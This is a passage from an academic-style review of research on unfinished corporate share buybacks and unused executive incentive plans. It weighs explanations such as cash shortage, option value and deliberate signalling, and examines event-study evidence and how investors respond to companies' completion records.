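If inability explained most unfinished buybacks, companies with more money should complete more of their buybacks. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies with higher cash flow bought more, and Chan and colleagues found that cash was important for first-year purchases. *Resource slack*, meaning cash, staff or capacity beyond what current operations need, seems to help companies carry out buybacks. But Westphal and Zajac found that companies with higher cash flow per share carried out less of their plans, and those with more debt carried out slightly more.

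Both effects are small. When cash flow per share was one standard deviation higher, companies bought about 0.6 percentage points less of their plan each year, compared with an average of 9 percent. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt relative to equity added less than 0.1 points, too little to matter in practice.

The conflict may come partly from the measures. Westphal and Zajac's "cash flow" is income before extraordinary items, an accounting profit that can differ greatly from the cash a company has available. Dividing it by the number of shares also distorts comparisons between companies. If two companies each earn $100 million, but one has 20 million shares and the other has 100 million, the first earns $5 a share and the second $1. The model then predicts that the first will buy 0.8 points less of its plan each year, although neither is richer. The quick ratio, which compares cash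 and other liquid assets with debts due soon, is a better measure of spare money, and it had no clear effect.

The size of the announced plan may also affect the completion rate. Suppose a rich company announces a buyback of 10 million shares and buys 2 million, while an otherwise similar but poorer company announces 2 million and buys 1 million. The rich company buys twice as many shares but completes only 20 percent of its plan, compared with 50 percent for the poorer one. A company with more cash can therefore buy more shares and still have a lower completion rate.

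The samples also differed, since only Westphal and Zajac's appears to include programs announced just after the 1987 crash. If profitable companies announced large buybacks to calm investors and stopped buying once prices recovered, this could have contributed to a negative link between profit and completion.

The purchases themselves could partly explain the debt result. A buyback reduces a company's equity, which raises its debt-to-equity ratio. Westphal and Zajac measured debt a year before each purchase, but they followed each plan for five years. A company that bought heavily in the first year would therefore enter the second with a higher ratio.

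A positive link between cash and purchases suggests that some companies fail to buy because they can't afford to. It fits the option explanation equally well, since a company needs cash to buy when the price is low. A negative link would fit Jensen's argument about free cash flow, because managers with the most spare cash have the most to lose by returning it. But very profitable companies may also have better uses for their money. Given the problems with Westphal and Zajac's measure, their result is weak evidence of self-interest, and the finding that companies with more cash buy more is more reliable.

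Cash shortages also seem to matter mainly after the announcement. *The option and decision to repurchase stock* (2014) divides a program into announcement, implementation and withdrawal, and reports that temporary cash and risk affect only implementation. This suggests that companies sometimes announce programs without temporary cash to spare, and that a later shortage can slow their purchases.

Some companies, however, could have bought back more shares than they did. *Three Essays on Actual Share Repurchases* (Wu, 2023) found that companies carried out more of a recent program when analysts asked short, blunt questions about their purchases. If the questions led them to buy more, they presumably already had the money.

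### Buybacks announced to mislead investors

Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues looked for deliberate deception in 7,725 American programs announced between 1980 and 2000. They could not observe intent, so they looked for companies whose managers seemed under pressure to raise the share price and were already using aggressive accounting to make profits look better.

Reported earnings equal cash flow plus accruals, which are accounting adjustments for things like sales that customers haven't yet paid for. Managers have some discretion over these adjustments. Chan and colleagues used data from other companies in the same industry and year to estimate the accruals expected from a company's sales growth and its property and equipment. They treated the rest as discretionary. If a company reports $100 million in earnings and $60 million in cash flow, its accruals are $40 million. If the expected accruals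 are $10 million, the other $30 million counts as discretionary.

The suspect companies were those in the highest fifth for discretionary accruals, especially those whose shares had also done badly in the quarter before the announcement. Shares in this most suspect group had lost more than 20 percent in the previous year. The next table gives excess returns, meaning a share's return minus its expected return over the same period. The four-year figures compare each share with those of companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio.

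| Programs | Excess return around the announcement | Excess return over the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 15.6% |
| Lowest fifth for discretionary accruals | Just over 2% | 36.9% |
| Highest fifth for discretionary accruals | Just over 2% | 7.8% (not significant) |
| Highest fifth, with poor recent returns | 2.3% | −5.8% |

Investors initially responded about as well to suspect companies as to the others, but the suspects' shares did not later outperform. Their chief executives had also exercised nearly twice as many stock options in the year before the announcement as chief executives of companies in the lowest fifth. Executives usually sell the shares they get this way, which they would have less reason to do if they thought the shares were undervalued, so overconfidence is also a less likely explanation for the buyback. But these executives held more exercisable options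 to begin with, which may account for some of the difference.

The purchases are weaker evidence of deceit. Companies in the highest fifth completed about 54 percent of their programs in the first year, compared with 58 to 60 percent for companies generally. Even these companies bought a good deal of stock on average, and Chan and colleagues accept that their managers were not entirely intent on sending a false signal.

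Inability could explain some of the remaining gap, because cash flow at the suspect companies had been falling for two years. But these companies still held more cash relative to their assets than was typical for their industry, and the gap in purchases remained after Chan and colleagues controlled for cash. On balance, the evidence suggests that some managers held back money they could have spent, but it can't identify which ones.

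The published version, *Share repurchases as a potential tool to mislead investors* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2010), concludes more cautiously that only "a limited number of managers" may have used buybacks to mislead, and that the tactic brought no long-run benefit. Ikenberry also stressed in an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau that such programs are rare. If the five accrual groups were of similar size and the researchers split the top one evenly, the most suspect group would contain about a tenth of all programs. The number meant to deceive would be smaller still, since many of these companies did buy shares.

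### How finance executives explain shortfalls

For *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, Baker, Veit and Powell wrote to executives at 642 American companies that had announced buybacks between January 1998 and September 1999, and 218 replied. About 29 percent said that at some point since 1995 their company had bought fewer shares than it announced.

Sixty-one executives gave a total of 92 reasons for the shortfalls at their own companies. The published percentages imply that 24 of these reasons were that the program was still running, 15 that the share price had risen, 11 that the company needed the money elsewhere, and 11 that it had always intended the announced number as a maximum. Mergers and other reorganizations were the most common reasons not on the list the executives were given.

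These answers support every explanation except deliberate symbolism. That is unsurprising, because the questionnaire did not offer "we never meant to buy" as a reason, and an SEC lawyer had told the researchers that announcing more than a company intends to buy is fraud. Executives were more willing to suspect other companies, and about 39 percent said that firms frequently announce more shares than they intend to buy. That figure measures beliefs about other people's motives, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

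The claim that the number was only a maximum can be partly checked. Baker and colleagues read a sample of *Wall Street Journal* reports on the announcements and found that fewer than 5 percent of companies had described the number that way. The executives may have honestly intended it as a maximum, but the newspaper's readers would seldom have known that.

### Signs that help to separate the explanations

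The table shows what evidence an outsider would tend to find under each explanation. A single program may fit more than one column.

| Sign | Deliberate symbolism | Unused option | Inability or disagreement | Delayed or changed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price path | Few purchases even when managers call the shares cheap | Purchases during dips, few after a rise | Purchases depend more on cash than on price | Purchases start late, or stop after an event such as a merger |
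| Cash | Ample, but the company keeps it or spends it on expansion | Enough to buy if the price falls | Short, or in dispute between departments | Enough at first, then needed for a new purpose |
| Budget and staff | No broker, funds or person in charge | Broker and funds ready, with a price limit | Too little money or staff, or nobody clearly in charge | In place, then moved to other work |
| Insiders' share sales | Sales soon after the announcement, if the aim was to lift the price | Few sales while managers consider the shares cheap | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
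| Managers' accounts | A shared private view that differs from the public one | Agreement on the price at which to buy | Conflicting views of what the company had decided | Agreement on the original aim and on what changed |
| Statement when the program lapses | Silence, or a new announcement | The shares became too expensive | An admission of shortage, or a vague reason | A specific event or a new use for the money |

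Whether a company set aside budget and staff is especially informative, because a company that never intends to buy back shares has little reason to prepare. Since 2000, an SEC rule has let American companies adopt trading plans that schedule purchases in advance. A company that adopts one gives up some of its freedom to wait, which is evidence that it means to buy.

Insiders' share sales are harder to interpret. An executive who announces a buyback to keep control of the company's cash, as Westphal and Zajac suggest, has no need to sell her own shares. Sales can also follow an announcement for innocent reasons, since many companies let executives trade only in certain weeks of the year. *Equity based compensation and the timing of share repurchases* (2025) says there is little systematic evidence on whether chief executives time buybacks for their own gain, though earlier studies tended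 to suggest that they do.

Statements made after a program lapses are the least reliable evidence of why it lapsed, because any company can blame the share price. Silence is also weak evidence, because only 46 percent of the executives in Baker and colleagues' survey thought a company should publicly explain why it had not bought all the shares. Internal records from the time of the announcement, such as board papers that set a price limit or a budget for the purchases, are better evidence.

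### The buybacks announced after the 1987 crash

Many companies announced buybacks after the stock market crash of October 1987 and then did not carry them out. In a 1989 study summarized by Baker and colleagues, Netter and Mitchell suggested that the companies wanted to raise their share prices and no longer needed to buy once the announcement had done so.

Share prices after the announcements give mixed support to the option explanation. If companies failed to buy because their shares had recovered, those that bought nothing should have seen larger price rises than those that bought. This was true of companies traded over the counter. Between the second and fortieth days after the announcement, those that bought nothing had an average excess return of 12.6 percent, compared with about 5.5 percent for those that bought. But among companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges,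 the average was about 5.4 percent for both groups, so the price recovery does not explain which of them bought.

Netter and Mitchell found no evidence that insiders had tried to profit from knowing about the buybacks in advance. This counts against the idea that executives announced them for quick personal gain, but they may still have wanted to calm investors and keep the cash. The returns also can't show whether a company was short of money, had hired a broker, or had set a price at which it would buy.

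Even with a full record of prices, deliberate symbolism would be hard to tell from a sincere plan that became unnecessary. If the share price recovered, an executive who meant to buy only at a low price and one who never meant to buy would both have bought nothing. They would have acted differently only if the shares had stayed cheap, so the most informative companies are those whose shares did not recover. If those companies had enough cash, still considered their shares cheap and bought nothing, deliberate symbolism would become the more likely explanation. The average returns can't be used to separate the two explanations because they combine companies whose shares recovered with those whose shares did not.

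## How investors rewarded incentive plans that were never used

In a 1998 study, Westphal and Zajac found that share prices rose by about 2 percent around the announcement of a new incentive plan, whether or not the company made grants under it. Companies with unused plans were less likely to reform their boards afterward. The immediate price rise is fairly well supported, but some of the study's other figures are inconsistent.

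### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved share prices. The researcher finds the date of the news, estimates what each share would have returned without it, and subtracts that from the actual return to get the excess return. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, describe the usual method, which starts with a period before the news, such as 250 to 50 days earlier, and measures how the share normally moves with the market. The calculation for each day is then:

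excess return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here, a is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b, its beta, measures how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market rises 0.5 percent, the share should rise 0.6 percent. If the share instead rises 2.6 percent, its excess return is 2 percent.

One company's share price may have jumped for an unrelated reason, so the researcher averages the excess returns of many companies. She then adds up the daily averages over a chosen window and compares the total with its standard error. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, explain that the standard error grows with the square root of the number of days, because each extra day brings more unrelated price movements. They calculate that six companies are enough to detect a 10 percent reaction on a single known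 day. If the same reaction is spread over six months, a researcher would detect it only 65 percent of the time, even with 200 companies.

The method also depends on three assumptions that McWilliams and Siegel list: investors did not expect the news, they responded to it quickly, and nothing else important happened to the companies during the window.

Westphal and Zajac used the date each company mailed its proxy statement as the event date, and compared each share's return with that of a portfolio of shares with similar betas. Their shortest window covered the mailing date and the day before. The others lasted 11, 31 and 390 days.

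### Share prices rose with or without grants

The table shows the average two-day excess returns for the 197 plans in the study, both overall and by whether the company gave the agency explanation (that the plan would make managers serve shareholders).

| Plans | Number | Two-day excess return |
|---|---|---|
| All with grants | 95 | 1.85% |
| All without grants | 102 | 2.13% |
| With grants and an agency explanation | 44 | 2.15% |
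| With grants, no agency explanation | 51 | 1.44% |
| Without grants, with an agency explanation | 53 | 2.83% |
| Without grants or an agency explanation | 49 | 1.37% |

A rise of 2.13 percent adds about $43 million to the market value of a $2 billion company. The wording seems to have mattered more than the grants, since companies with unused plans had about twice the return if they gave an agency explanation than if they did not. Companies that gave only some other explanation had no clear rise in share price.

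Westphal and Zajac also ran a regression that controlled for the board's power, earlier stock option grants, institutional ownership and the time of adoption. An agency explanation added 1.8 percentage points to the two-day return, with a standard error of 0.6. Leaving the plan unused lowered the return by an estimated 0.4 points, but the standard error was 0.7, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1 point. The study therefore gives better evidence that shares rose after companies adopted unused plans than that investors were indifferent to whether companies made grants under them.

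### Inconsistencies in the published returns

Some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other. The average for all unused plans should equal the mean of the averages for plans with and without an agency explanation, weighted by the number of plans in each group. The next table compares the published averages with this calculation.

| Window | With grants, published | With grants, recalculated | Without grants, published | Without grants, recalculated |
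|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.85% | 1.77% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| 11 days | 2.12% | 1.72% | 1.79% | 1.83% |
| 31 days | 0.86% | 1.41% | 1.15% | 1.44% |
| 390 days | 1.59% | 1.60% | 1.96% | 1.75% |

The largest discrepancies are in the 31-day window. The published 390-day average for all 197 plans is 1.99 percent, but it must lie between the averages for plans with and without grants, which are listed as 1.59 and 1.96 percent. Misprints or errors in digitizing the journal could explain the discrepancies. The recalculated returns are all still positive, and the two-day figure for unused plans is exactly right.

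The published standard deviations are a more serious problem because the significance tests depend on them. For unused plans, the standard deviation is 0.84 percentage points over two days and 0.90 over 390 days. If these figures describe how much returns varied between companies, they are far too small. Kothari and Warner cite older data in which the typical daily standard deviation was 2.6 percent for companies on the New York and American stock exchanges. That implies about 3.7 percent over two days and 43 percent over 390 days (roughly 270 trading days).

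The figures might instead be standard errors of the average. With 102 companies and typical volatility, those errors would be about 0.4 points over two days and 4 points over 390 days. The published figures are too large for the two-day window and too small for the 390-day window.

Westphal and Zajac appear to have used the same figures both as standard errors and as the spread between companies. To calculate significance levels for the average returns, they used a test that Brown and Warner set out in 1985 and treated the figures as standard errors. But when they compared unused plans with and without an agency explanation over two days, they got a test statistic of 8.69, which can be reproduced only by treating the figures as the spread between companies. If the figures are standard errors, the statistic falls to about 1.2, too low to rule out chance. Assuming typical volatility instead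 gives about 2, which is borderline.

Assuming typical volatility, the two-day price rise of 2.13 percent is almost six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 390-day return of 1.96 percent is less than half its standard error, which makes it too imprecise to show whether the gains lasted. Kothari and Warner also warn that small errors in adjusting for risk hardly matter over a day or two but can make a large difference over a year.

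Other company news released at about the same time could also have affected share prices. McWilliams and Siegel reviewed 29 event studies in management journals and found that many did not state whether the researchers had checked for such news. In one study of companies that withdrew from South Africa, 37 percent had other important news within a three-day window. Without those companies, share prices showed no significant reaction in that window. Westphal and Zajac do not report removing companies with other news, but they cite research in which the shares of randomly chosen companies did not rise around the proxy mailing date. The arrival of an ordinary proxy statement therefore probably does not explain the increase.

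### Why investors may have overlooked the missing grants

An investor could have seen from the proxy statement announcing a plan that the company had made no grants, but would not have known what this meant. Westphal and Zajac do not assume that investors knew how often companies left plans unused, or knew that a company that made no grants at the start would never make any. An investor in 1986 might reasonably have expected the grants to come a year later.

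If so, the shares should have fallen when the next year's statement again showed no grants. The 390-day window was long enough to include that statement, but the returns are too noisy to detect a drop of one or two percentage points.

Some investors may also have traded before they knew the details. The two-day window ended on the day the company mailed the statement, before shareholders could have received it. Anyone who traded on the plan by then must have learned of it from another source, which may not have mentioned grants. The results were similar using the date the Securities and Exchange Commission received the statement.

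Westphal and Zajac suggest instead that investors use the market's past responses to predict how others will respond. If share prices have usually risen when companies adopted incentive plans, an investor who notices the missing grants may still buy because she expects others to. This could explain why large professional investors did not prevent the increase. Share prices rose after companies adopted unused plans, both where institutional ownership was above the median and where it was below. In the regression, which covered both used and unused plans, returns were higher at companies with more institutional ownership.

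Investors may also have been responding to the company's prospects. Kumar and Sopariwala (1992), in *The Effect of Adoption of Long-Term Performance Plans on Stock Prices*, found that excess returns were higher at companies whose earnings per share later grew faster. *The Performance of Firms Before and After They Adopt Accounting-Based Performance Plans* (2001) interprets the price rise as a response to private information about better future results. Morgan and Poulsen (2001) note that investors may learn something about future profits from a new plan, and that managers have some choice over its timing. This explanation works better for plans that were used, because an executive who expects to meet profit goals has good reason to want grants that pay out when she does.

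Investors would also have lost little by ignoring the grants if the plans did not improve performance even when used. Brockie Leonard and Mishra (1996), in *The Incentive Effects of Accounting Based Long‐Term Performance Plans*, compared companies' results in the six years before and after adoption. Results improved, but after adoption they did not differ significantly from those of similar companies without plans. However, Kumar and Sopariwala found that adoption was associated with later profit growth, so the evidence is mixed.

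### A study that found no reaction

In a 1992 study, Gaver, Gaver and Battistel found no significant share price reaction when companies adopted incentive plans. Westphal and Zajac report that Kumar and Sopariwala attributed this partly to the smaller companies in the sample, some of which were apparently outside the Fortune 1000.

The reply is plausible because, as Kothari and Warner note, smaller companies' shares tend to be more volatile. This makes a reaction of 1 or 2 percent harder to detect, so there could have been a reaction that was not statistically significant. But company size does not obviously explain why investors would value a plan less.

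The choice of date may also have affected the results. Gaver and colleagues measured at least some returns from the date of the annual meeting, after shareholders had received the proxy statement. If investors had already responded to the plan by then, those returns would have captured little of their reaction.

Two of the same researchers later reviewed the wider evidence in *The Market Reaction to Changes in Compensation Contracts* (Gaver and Gaver, 1997). They concluded that most studies report positive excess returns around changes in executive pay, but that problems of method make it impossible to say whether the changes caused the returns. Companies choose when to adopt a plan, and may do so when other things are also changing.

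Flammer and Bansal (2017) dealt with this problem by studying shareholder proposals on long-term executive pay that narrowly passed or failed. A company where 51 percent of votes favor a proposal is probably much like one where 49 percent do, so comparing them is close to a randomized experiment. Company value rose when the proposals passed. This is stronger evidence that investors value long-term incentives, but it does not show whether they would also reward a plan under which nobody received a grant.

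### Unused plans and board reform

Investors who wanted more control over management were also asking companies to appoint a chair other than the chief executive and to put more outside directors on the board. Westphal and Zajac tested whether a new incentive plan made these changes less likely over the next three years.

The coefficients in the model for separation of the two top posts measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The coefficient for an unused plan was −0.825, which means the odds of separation at a company with an unused plan were 0.44 times those at a company that had not adopted a plan.

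Separations occurred in about 5 percent of company-years in the study's data. If a company without a plan had that chance of a separation each year, a company with an unused plan would have a chance of about 2.3 percent. Over three years, the chance would be roughly 14 percent without a plan and 7 percent with an unused one. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds for a company with an unused plan could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the odds for a company without a plan.

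Plans with grants reduced the odds to about a third. Shareholders might reasonably worry less about the board once executives' pay depended on results, but an unused plan gave them no reason to. The effect of unused plans was also stronger where institutional investors owned more of the shares, although they had been the main advocates of reform.

Companies with unused plans also added fewer outside directors. That result is only narrowly statistically significant in a one-tailed test and would not be significant in a two-tailed test. The published table lists 4,488 company-years, but the method description gives 3,264.

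The estimates that divide plans by how companies justified them are harder to interpret. The coefficient for the separation of posts was −1.948 for unused plans with an agency explanation and −1.021 for those without one. The coefficient for all unused plans would normally lie between these two, but it is −0.825, which is weaker than both. The evidence for a reduction in reform is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact size or for the added effect of the explanation.

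A powerful chief executive could produce the same pattern by blocking both the grants and the reforms. Westphal and Zajac controlled for the board's earlier power, though their index could have missed less formal kinds of influence. The results for used plans also count against this explanation, because companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to use their plans, yet companies that did use them were even less likely to separate the two posts.

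If unused plans delay board reform, the delay matters more for governance than a 2 percent rise in the share price. A bad quarter can wipe out the price gain, but changes to the board usually last. Westphal and Zajac counted only 17 reversals, less than 5 percent of all the changes. A chief executive who remains board chair has more say over later decisions, including whether the company makes grants or carries out a buyback. An unused plan can therefore ease the pressure for reform and help her keep the power that let her leave the plan unused.

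## Whether audiences learn to discount repeated announcements

Investors who welcomed an incentive plan in 1986 that the company never used may not have known how often companies left such plans unused. That explanation becomes less plausible as unused programs accumulate, and investors could learn from them in two ways. They could conclude that companies often fail to carry out a type of program and respond less to every announcement of one, even from a company that has never made one before. Or they could track each company's record and respond less only to companies with poor ones. Research on buybacks has found little sign that investors learned to discount all announcements in the 1980s and early 1990s, but some evidence that they distinguish between companies.

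### What rational discounting would look like

Suppose a company's shares become worth 4 percent more if it carries out a buyback, and gain nothing if it doesn't. If investors think there is a 60 percent chance that the company will carry out the buyback, announcing it should raise the share price by 2.4 percent.

How fast investors should change their minds depends on how sure they were to begin with. A Beta(3,2) distribution describes investors who are as sure as if they had already seen three executed programs and two unexecuted ones. If the company then announces *n* programs and executes *k* of them, the new expectation is:

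expected completion = (3 + k) / (5 + n)

The table shows how the value of the next announcement changes for a company that carries out none of its programs and for one that carries out all of them.

| Past programs | Expected completion, none executed | Value of next announcement | Expected completion, all executed | Value of next announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2.4% | 60% | 2.4% |
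| 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 67% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 43% | 1.7% | 71% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 1.5% | 75% | 3.0% |

Even after three failures in a row, a rational investor pays more than half the original premium. A positive response to a company with a poor record therefore doesn't prove that investors have learned nothing. A weaker response to the next buyback announcement from companies with bad records than from those with good records would show that investors learn about individual companies.

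If investors learn about buybacks in general, the effect would be clearest among companies announcing their first one, because those companies have no record of their own. Suppose investors start with the same beliefs, treat all companies alike and see companies carry out 38 of 95 programs. Their expected completion rate falls to 41 percent, and a first-time announcement is worth about 1.6 percent instead of 2.4. If companies had instead carried out about 60 percent of the programs, the response would have stayed the same, because investors already expected that rate.

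Learning can also be too slow to detect. Investors with a Beta(30,20) distribution also expect 60 percent completion, but they are as sure as if they had seen 50 programs. Three failures lower their expectation only to 57 percent and the value of the next announcement only to about 2.3 percent. Older data on typical companies imply that share prices vary by about 3.7 percent over two days. With that much variation, a researcher comparing companies with no record and companies with three failures would need about 265 announcements from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 2.4 to 1.5 percent, and more than 10,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the fall to 2.3 percent.

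### Growing enthusiasm as fewer companies followed through

Zajac and Westphal (2004), in *The Social Construction of Market Value*, studied how investors' responses to buyback announcements changed over time. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), an article from Zajac's business school, describes the sample as 860 buyback plans announced between 1980 and 1994 by 463 companies from the 1980 Forbes 500 or Fortune 500. Investors responded negatively at first and positively from the mid-1980s. The announcements were of the same kind throughout, and Zajac and Westphal argue that investors' idea of good management had changed.

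Under the older "corporate logic", top managers were scarce professionals whose job was to make the company grow, and a company that returned cash to shareholders seemed to have run out of good investments. Under the "agency logic" that replaced it, returning cash was a safeguard against managers wasting it.

Zajac and Westphal then compared investors' responses to buyback announcements with what companies did afterward. The responses grew stronger while companies carried out a declining share of their plans. In the last eight years of the study, returns around the announcements were significantly above normal. If investors had been learning about buybacks in general, their responses should have weakened as unexecuted plans accumulated. Zajac and Westphal found the same pattern for executive incentive plans.

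This is good evidence that non-execution did not stop investors from responding to buyback announcements. It is weaker evidence that investors ignored non-execution, because they may have come to value executed buybacks more highly at the same time. In the example above, if that value rises from 4 to 6 percent while expected completion falls from 60 to 45 percent, the response to an announcement rises from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. The agency logic gives investors a reason to value executed buybacks more highly. Separating the two effects would require measuring how much investors valued a completed program.

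Investors may also have had little evidence to learn from. American companies did not yet have to report their purchases, and later estimates of average completion range from two-fifths to four-fifths. An investor who believed the higher figure would have seen no reason to become more skeptical.

The early negative response is also open to question. *The Timing and Source of Long-Run Returns Following Repurchases* (Bargeron, Bonaime and Thomas, 2017) cites a 1981 study by Vermaelen as evidence that share prices normally rise when companies announce open-market buybacks. Vermaelen's data must predate the shift that Zajac and Westphal describe. The results may differ because Zajac and Westphal studied only very large companies, but the disagreement makes the change from a negative to a positive response less certain than the later positive response itself.

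The 1987 crash also complicates the timing. Bargeron and colleagues count 844 authorizations in 1987, compared with 198 in 1986 and 278 in 1988. The eight years of clearly positive returns begin in 1987, so they include the post-crash buybacks that many companies did not carry out. That unusual year could have both raised the average response and lowered the average completion rate, but it can't explain why the response remained positive until 1994.

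### Responding to what other investors will do

Westphal and Zajac had earlier suggested that investors try to predict one another's responses to incentive plans. Similar behavior could explain why buyback announcements kept raising share prices even if many investors doubted that companies would buy back the shares.

Suppose an investor thinks that a new buyback justifies only a 0.5 percent rise in the company's share price, because she expects the company to buy few shares. Share prices rose by 2 percent after the last several announcements, so she buys at once, expecting other investors to push the price up again and hoping to sell at the higher price. Other doubters do the same, and their purchases raise the price by 2 percent. That rise gives investors more reason to expect another after the next announcement. The price rises can therefore continue without investors learning whether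 companies carry out the buybacks they announce.

Bargeron and colleagues found that the excess returns in the four years after an authorization came largely from sudden price rises when the company announced another buyback or received a takeover bid. Nearly half of all authorizations were followed by another from the same company within three years. These results suggest that an investor who held the shares because she expected the market to welcome the next announcement would often have been right and would have made money on average, whatever she thought of the purchases.

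If prices rose only because investors expected them to, one might expect the rise to reverse eventually. Companies with no later buyback announcement or takeover bid had average excess returns close to zero, which shows no reversal, but even a full reversal could easily go unnoticed. A 2 percent rise that disappeared evenly over four years would lower returns by only about 0.04 percentage points a month, and the corresponding estimate for programs that companies had announced as complete has a standard error of about 0.14 points.

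Share prices can also rise for a rational reason when the company buys nothing. In *The Share Repurchase Announcement Puzzle*, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen propose that a buyback announcement draws attention to a company whose shares are much too cheap. Speculators then buy the shares, so the company doesn't have to. On this account, investors with perfect memories could go on welcoming announcements from companies that never bought a share, because the gain never came from the purchases. Both this account and the option explanation, in which the permission to buy has value in itself, predict that a company's completion record should matter little when it next announces a buyback. Evidence on individual companies can help test that prediction.

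### Doubts that analysts kept to themselves

Unlike prices, a survey can reveal what investors privately believe. *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* (2011) examined pluralistic ignorance among securities analysts, who publish earnings forecasts and recommend which shares to buy. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt something but each thinks most others accept it.

Suppose ten analysts follow a company and seven of them doubt that its buyback is a good sign. Each doubter thinks most of her colleagues approve, so she publishes a favorable forecast to avoid standing out. She then sees nine favorable forecasts from her colleagues, although six of them share her doubts, and she is even less likely to speak up the next time.

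The researchers argued that analysts systematically underestimate how many others share their reservations, and that they respond to buybacks with more positive forecasts and recommendations than their own views justify. Analysts who often talk to one another should make this mistake less, since private conversation is one of the few ways to learn what colleagues think. A conference version from the previous year, *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans*, used original survey data from a large sample of analysts at brokerage firms and found strong support for these predictions.

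Analysts have other reasons to publish favorable views, such as keeping on good terms with the companies they cover. But a wish to please managers does not explain why analysts misjudge their colleagues' opinions, or why those who talk to colleagues more often misjudge them less. This link with communication is the most informative part of the evidence, although analysts who talk more may also be better informed in other ways.

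The survey fits Zajac and Westphal's account of the market, except that the analysts are wrong about what their colleagues think, while an investor who buys because others will buy can be right about what they will do. The analysts' mistake also makes the favorable consensus more fragile, because most of them already have doubts and need only learn that their colleagues share them.

Still, the survey was about analysts' doubts that a buyback reflects well on a company's prospects. An analyst could have those doubts and still expect the company to buy every share it announced. The results help explain how approval of buybacks outlasted private skepticism, but they are only indirect evidence on whether anyone discounted announcements because they doubted companies would follow through.

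### How investors respond to a company's own record

Bonaimé (2012), in *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns*, tested the second kind of learning by comparing companies' past buyback completion rates with how their share prices responded to new announcements. Companies that had completed more of their earlier buybacks had higher announcement returns and also completed more of the new program. Investors therefore had good reason to give less weight to announcements from companies with poor records.

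This is the pattern the example predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that purchases don't matter to investors at all. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen's account could explain why a company gets some reward for an announcement it never acts on, but not why the reward depends on whether the company carried out its previous one.

Spare cash could also explain the pattern, instead of reputation. A company with plenty of it will probably complete most of its programs, and investors may welcome its next buyback because they can see the cash, not because of its record. A stricter test would compare a company's announcement returns before and after it abandoned a program, and check whether they fell by more than those of a similar company that had finished one.

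Bonaimé also found that companies with low past completion rates were more likely to announce an accelerated repurchase, which commits them to buying. This makes reputation more plausible, because a company with a history of unfinished programs needs a binding contract more than a trusted company does to make its announcement believable. Managers who choose the contract for this reason must think that investors remember, although some may simply want to reduce the share count quickly.

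The financial penalty for a poor record may be small. In the example, three unexecuted programs reduce the value of the next announcement by 0.9 percentage points, or $18 million for a $2 billion company. An executive who wants to keep control of several hundred million dollars could easily accept that cost. Wu observes that companies seem to lose little value even if they buy nothing after an announcement. This is compatible with Bonaimé's finding, because investors can discount a company's next announcement without hurting the company much.

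### Why finishing a program can be bad news

Yamaguchi (2021), in *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases*, found that share prices in Japan often fall when a company finishes a buyback program, the opposite of what one might expect if investors reward companies for following through. Japanese companies announce the end of a buyback as well as the beginning, and report how many shares they bought and how much they spent. Returns fell significantly when a company announced that it had completed a program and did not announce a new one at the same time. They were also lower around these announcements when the company had completed more of its program.

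Yamaguchi's explanation is that investors take a high completion rate as a sign that the company has finished buying and does not intend to buy more in the near future. He distinguishes two freedoms that managers believe buybacks give them. The first, which he calls flexibility in credibility, is to announce a buyback and not carry it out. The second, which he calls flexibility in continuity, is to stop after one program. Bonaimé's results suggest that using the first freedom has a drawback for the company, and Yamaguchi's suggest the same for the second.

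A reliable company can still disappoint investors. By the time it finishes a program, investors have usually seen much of the buying in its accounts, and the share price reflects it. But they don't yet know whether another program will follow. Continuing the example, if they see a 50 percent chance of a new announcement worth 2.4 percent, the price already includes 1.2 percent for it. Announcing a new program then raises the price by the other 1.2 percent, and news that there won't be one lowers it by 1.2 percent.

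American data show the same pattern. Bargeron and colleagues collected 3,089 announcements of completed programs and found that in 1,566 cases, about half, the company announced a new program at the same time. They cite their earlier finding that share prices rose on average when a completion came with a new program and fell when it didn't. But American companies can choose whether to announce a completion. Bargeron and colleagues estimated that companies completed 8,091 of the 14,710 programs with usable data within three years, but announced only about a quarter of those completions. The Japanese data are a better test because companies there can't keep quiet about a program that ended badly.

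Yamaguchi measured the response to the end of an old program, while Bonaimé measured the response to the start of a new one, so their results don't mean that investors prefer companies to break their word. A company with a high completion rate may lose a little when it finishes a buyback and gain when it announces the next. But the two effects give managers opposing incentives. A company with no further buyback planned has some reason to leave its last one unfinished, so that investors can still hope for more purchases.

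### Why the two sets of findings can both be right

Zajac and Westphal studied the average response to all announcements, which can stay nearly the same even as investors learn a good deal about individual companies. Suppose half the companies in the example have executed three programs and half have executed none. Their next announcements are worth 3.0 and 1.5 percent, respectively. The average, 2.25 percent, is close to the original 2.4 percent, although investors now value the first group's announcements twice as highly as the second's.

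Learning about individual companies can't explain the whole result, though. The average response could rise if reliable companies made a growing share of the announcements, but then the completion rate should have risen too, and Zajac and Westphal found that it fell. For the response to grow while the completion rate fell, investors must have come to value buybacks more, cared less about whether companies completed them, or bought shares because they expected others to buy.

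The difference in period also matters because investors in the 1980s had few individual companies' records to learn from. In Bargeron and colleagues' data, companies with at least two authorizations in the previous five years made 9 percent of authorizations in the 1980s, 29 percent in the 1990s and 34 percent in the 2000s. The 1980s figure is probably somewhat low because the data begin in 1979 and miss earlier programs. Even over the full 31 years, 3,336 of the 7,437 companies announced only one buyback, so investors could judge those announcements only by what other companies had done.

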